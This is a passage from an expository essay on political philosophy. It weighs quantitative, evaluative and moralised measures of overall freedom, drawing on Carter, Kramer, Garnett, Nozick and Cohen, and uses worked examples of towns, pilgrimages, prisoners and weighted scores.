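Town A therefore ranks higher only if m is greater than 2. With m at 1.5, town B ranks higher, by 1.14 to 0.64, even though the pilgrimage is the most valuable event. The best-member measure would rank town A first for any m above 1. So in a partly evaluative measure, the number of options limits how much the judgement of worth can affect the ranking. But to agree on the ranking, the believer and the secular resident still have to agree on whether m is above 2.

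Kramer argues that "overall freedom" has two legitimate senses, one purely quantitative and one partly evaluative. He accuses Carter of begging the question by assuming that people who use evaluative measures must be trying to find the purely quantitative amount. Garnett replies that the dispute is about the meaning of "an amount of freedom" rather than "freedom", and that treating an amount as a matter of quantity doesn't beg the question. This is a good reply if everyone already uses "amount" that way, but Kramer could say that his evaluative multipliers help to determine the quantity.

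Kramer also requires that his multipliers reflect only values that freedom serves whatever it is freedom to do. If autonomy is one of them, freedom of worship could have a large multiplier because it matters to a person's autonomy, but not because God rewards worship. Carter has said he never understood why this restriction helps, since a multiplier still depends on the worth of being free to do one specific thing. He seems right that the restriction does not turn specific value into non-specific value, but it does make the measure somewhat more neutral. The believer and the secular resident may agree about autonomy when they disagree about God, although the restriction would not help with a monk who thinks autonomy is less important than others do.

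### Freedoms to do harmful things

Carter argues in *Freedom Without Trimmings* (2022) that an evaluative measure of freedom leads to a paradox because a particular freedom can be valuable, disvaluable, or neither. Suppose, for example, that disvaluable freedoms have negative weights. A resident can go to the fair, which has a weight of 3, and can drink from a poisoned spring, which has a weight of −2, so her total is 1. If a guard stops her from reaching the spring, her total rises to 3. On this measure, he has made her freer by preventing her from doing something.

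Kramer avoids the paradox by sorting freedoms into two categories, valuable and not valuable. The freedom to drink poison is then in the same category as the freedom to count blades of grass, and neither needs a negative weight. Carter objects that this division is artificial and creates new conceptual problems. One is that the measure would include how much better the fair is than counting grass, but not how much worse the poison is. If worth affects the amount of freedom, it is hard to see why it should do so in only one direction.

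Kramer has a reason for refusing to treat harmful freedoms as worthless. In *Liberalism with Excellence* (2017), he argues that someone who removes a sane adult's freedom to harm herself, in order to protect her, shows a lack of trust in her judgement. So the freedom to do something harmful can be worth having even if doing it would be a disaster. This makes it less surprising that the guard at the spring reduces her freedom. But it also suggests that we should assign worth to freedoms and not to the actions they allow, in which case the freedom to use the poisoned spring might have value.

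### How much food is on the plate?

Carter objects that evaluative measures merge the question of how much freedom someone has with the question of how much that freedom is worth. Shnayderman (2019), in *Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation*, replies that measuring ordinary things sometimes involves similar value judgements, when those things need a common unit. For example, a plate of boiled potatoes can have as many calories as a plate of croissants but fill people up far more, so the two plates contain the same amount of food when measured by calories but different amounts when measured by satiety. Shnayderman suggests that we use calories because we care about food as a source of energy and a cause of obesity, and because people in rich countries worry about obesity more than hunger.

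The example shows that values can affect how we define a quantity without making it any less a quantity. But Carter already admits he had ethical reasons for choosing physical extent as his unit. And once we have chosen calories, two nutritionists who disagree about the dangers of obesity will still find the same number of calories in a croissant. Kramer's multipliers are different, because they require judgements about the worth of particular freedoms after we have chosen the formula.

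An index of air pollution that weights each substance by how much it harms people's health would be a closer parallel. People would naturally say that a town with a high score has more pollution, even if a town with a lower score has a greater mass of pollutants in its air. This supports Shnayderman's view that a quantity can be partly evaluative. However, the index is useful to everyone because hardly anybody disputes that damaged lungs are bad. The residents disagree about the worth of pilgrimages, so they would calculate different amounts of freedom from the same facts.

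Shnayderman also denies that an evaluative measure combines freedom's non-specific value with something separate. When we measure the water in a glass, we also measure hydrogen and oxygen, but only as constituents of the water. He thinks that physical extent and specific value could likewise be constituents of non-specific value. The position is coherent, but the comparison makes it look easier than it is. A water molecule always contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Nothing similar determines the proportion of specific value to physical extent, so somebody has to choose it.

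### Three components and their weights

Garnett resolves the three incompatible claims by making non-specific value depend on both variety and quantity. Once specific value is added, a person's position with respect to liberty depends on three separate rankings: how many freedoms she has, how varied they are, and how valuable each one is. He thinks the amount of liberty may be a relatively small part of that position.

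He gives no formula for combining the rankings, but a simple weighted average shows what depends on the weights. Suppose a devout council scores each town out of ten.

| | Quantity | Variety | Specific value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Town B | 10 | 8 | 3 |

If specific value has weight s, and quantity and variety split the rest equally, town A scores 4.5 + 4.5s and town B scores 9 − 6s. Town A therefore ranks higher if s is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. The council could produce either ranking by changing s, without changing its opinion about pilgrimages.

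Carter had criticised weights like these as arbitrary. Garnett answers that they depend on how strong the reasons for neutrality are, which philosophers can debate on its merits. A council should choose a low s if it takes its own fallibility seriously or thinks people ought to live by their own judgement, and a higher s if it thinks these reasons for neutrality are weak.

This does put values back into the weights, as Garnett acknowledges. These values are more general than a view about pilgrimages, and people who disagree about religion may share them. But a religious dispute can also move from the scores to the weights. The priest may believe that God has revealed the worth of pilgrimages, so the council can't be mistaken about it. He will then give fallibility little weight and choose an s of 0.8, while the secular resident chooses 0.2. The council could try to avoid this by asking how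 often governments in general are mistaken about religion, but the priest will reply that those governments had a false religion.

The weights may also have to vary from case to case. A council could have strong reasons to be neutral about worship but weak ones to be neutral about poison. It would then have to decide which disputes deserve neutrality before choosing the weights, and people who disagree about worship may also disagree about which disputes those are.

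Separate rankings still have an advantage over a single blended score, because some comparisons don't need weights. A town that adds the pilgrimage to town B's concert and fair ranks higher than town B in quantity, variety and specific value if nobody thinks the pilgrimage is harmful. The council could also base specific values only on what all its residents' moral and religious views endorse. If that gave both towns 6 for specific value, town B would rank higher for every s below 1. The believer would object that the council had reached agreement by leaving out what made town A better.

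Garnett's division also shows what Carter and Kramer still disagree about. If a government published one number for the extent of people's freedom and another for its worth, both philosophers could use the figures, but they would disagree about which number a principle of equal freedom should equalise. Suppose one citizen has ten minor freedoms with a weight of 2 each, and another has four important freedoms with a weight of 5 each. All fourteen have the same physical extent. Both citizens have a weighted total of 20, but Carter, who believes people have a right to equal freedom, would say the second citizen has less of it.

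### Does a justly jailed prisoner lose freedom?

Values can also enter a measure through what it counts as a constraint. On a *moralised* definition of freedom, only wrongful interference makes a person unfree. Suppose two prisoners in identical cells can each do five things, and guards prevent each from doing another 95. One is guilty and had a fair trial, while the other is innocent. Steiner's measure divides the number of free actions by the total number of free and prevented actions, so each prisoner scores 5/100, or 0.05. If we count only wrongful prevention, the innocent prisoner still scores 0.05, but the guilty one scores 5/5, or 1, the highest possible score.

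The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick relied on a related idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry. Once the others have paired off, the last man and the last woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick held that their choice is still voluntary, because the others had a right to marry as they did. He argued that a worker who must take a bad job or starve also chooses voluntarily, if everyone else has acted within their rights. Nozick was writing about voluntary choice, but Carter thinks he also presupposed a moralised definition of freedom.

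G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, attacked such definitions in a series of articles in the 1980s and 1990s. He thought it absurd to deny that a properly convicted murderer is unfree in prison. He also argued that libertarians who use a moralised definition cannot defend private property by appealing to freedom. Suppose the wool merchant fences off a field that pilgrims used to cross. Such a libertarian says the merchant has not made them unfree, because the field is his. If the pilgrims ask why the law should let anyone own the field, the libertarian can't answer that private property protects freedom, because he has already used property rights to define freedom.

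Under this definition, the residents can't measure how the fence affects freedom until they know who rightly owns the field. The pilgrims have lost no freedom if it belongs to the merchant, but they have if his grandfather stole it from the village. The problem is worse when the dispute is about religion, because a council that thinks heretics deserve prison could lock them all up and report that nobody had become less free.

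Carter agrees with Cohen and adds that the problem affects the left as well as the right. Dworkin, an egalitarian, moralises freedom more openly than Nozick. If each defines freedom by his own theory of justice, neither can appeal to freedom to show that the other's theory is wrong. Without a moralised definition, a property law that stops poor people from using most things clearly limits their freedom. Carter thinks that libertarians who oppose redistribution would then have to admit that they favour unequal freedom.

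Ralf Bader is one of the few philosophers who explicitly defend moralised freedom. He objects that if we count opportunities to torture and murder as freedoms, the fact that something is a freedom gives us no reason to protect it. Someone who uses a non-moralised definition can reply that the murderer's loss of freedom is real but justified. This reply fits how people usually argue about punishment, since they think a prison sentence needs a justification and a longer one needs a stronger justification. If a justly jailed prisoner lost no freedom, loss of freedom could not be the reason his sentence needed a justification.

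Kramer's view shows that values can affect the weights without affecting what counts as a constraint. *Defining, Measuring And Defending Liberty* (Sternberg, 2008) describes Kramer's account of liberty as non-moralised, and on that account both prisoners are unfree to leave. The multipliers may reflect how important leaving is, but they don't depend on whether the guards are right to lock the door.

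### Asking first why freedom is valuable

Philosophers often define freedom first and then ask what makes it valuable. A recent argument reverses this order, building on Dworkin's view that disputes about political concepts are disputes about the values behind them. It distinguishes two reasons for caring about freedom. The first is that freedom is good, usually because it makes people's lives go better. The second is that people are agents who set their own ends, which gives others a reason not to interfere with them, whether or not being left alone benefits them.

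These reasons support different definitions. If freedom matters because people benefit from having options, a landslide that blocks the road to the shrine can harm pilgrims as much as a council that closes it. That is a reason to define freedom as ability and count natural obstacles too. If freedom matters because people should not interfere with one another, the landslide is irrelevant, which is a reason to count only human obstacles, as Steiner does. On this definition, a resident too weak to walk to the shrine is free to go, provided nobody stops her. If freedom matters because people should not violate one another's rights, there is a reason to adopt Bader's moralised definition.

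This view explains why further examples rarely settle disputes about definitions. It is not value-independent, though a definition chosen for moral reasons can still be value-free, as Steiner's is.

The argument is less useful for choosing a single definition, because most people value freedom for both reasons, and the two lead to different conclusions about the landslide. The argument's defenders answer that a theory of justice only needs a definition that fits the reasons it relies on. This answer is more useful to a philosopher working with one theory than to a council whose residents hold several.

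The second reason also weakens Carter's inference from value to amount. If every interference with an agent needs a justification, freedom has value whatever it is freedom to do, but nothing yet follows about how much of it anyone has. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein says that equal freedom, in Kant's account, is not about people having equal amounts of a benefit. A council that followed this view could ask whom each new rule would stop, from doing what, and why, without measuring anybody's freedom. But sometimes every available policy stops somebody, as when the council must close either the road to the shrine or the road to the fair. It could choose the closure that is easier to justify, but to know which would leave people freer, it needs a measure. Steiner needs one too, because he thinks justice requires that everyone have an equal share of freedom.
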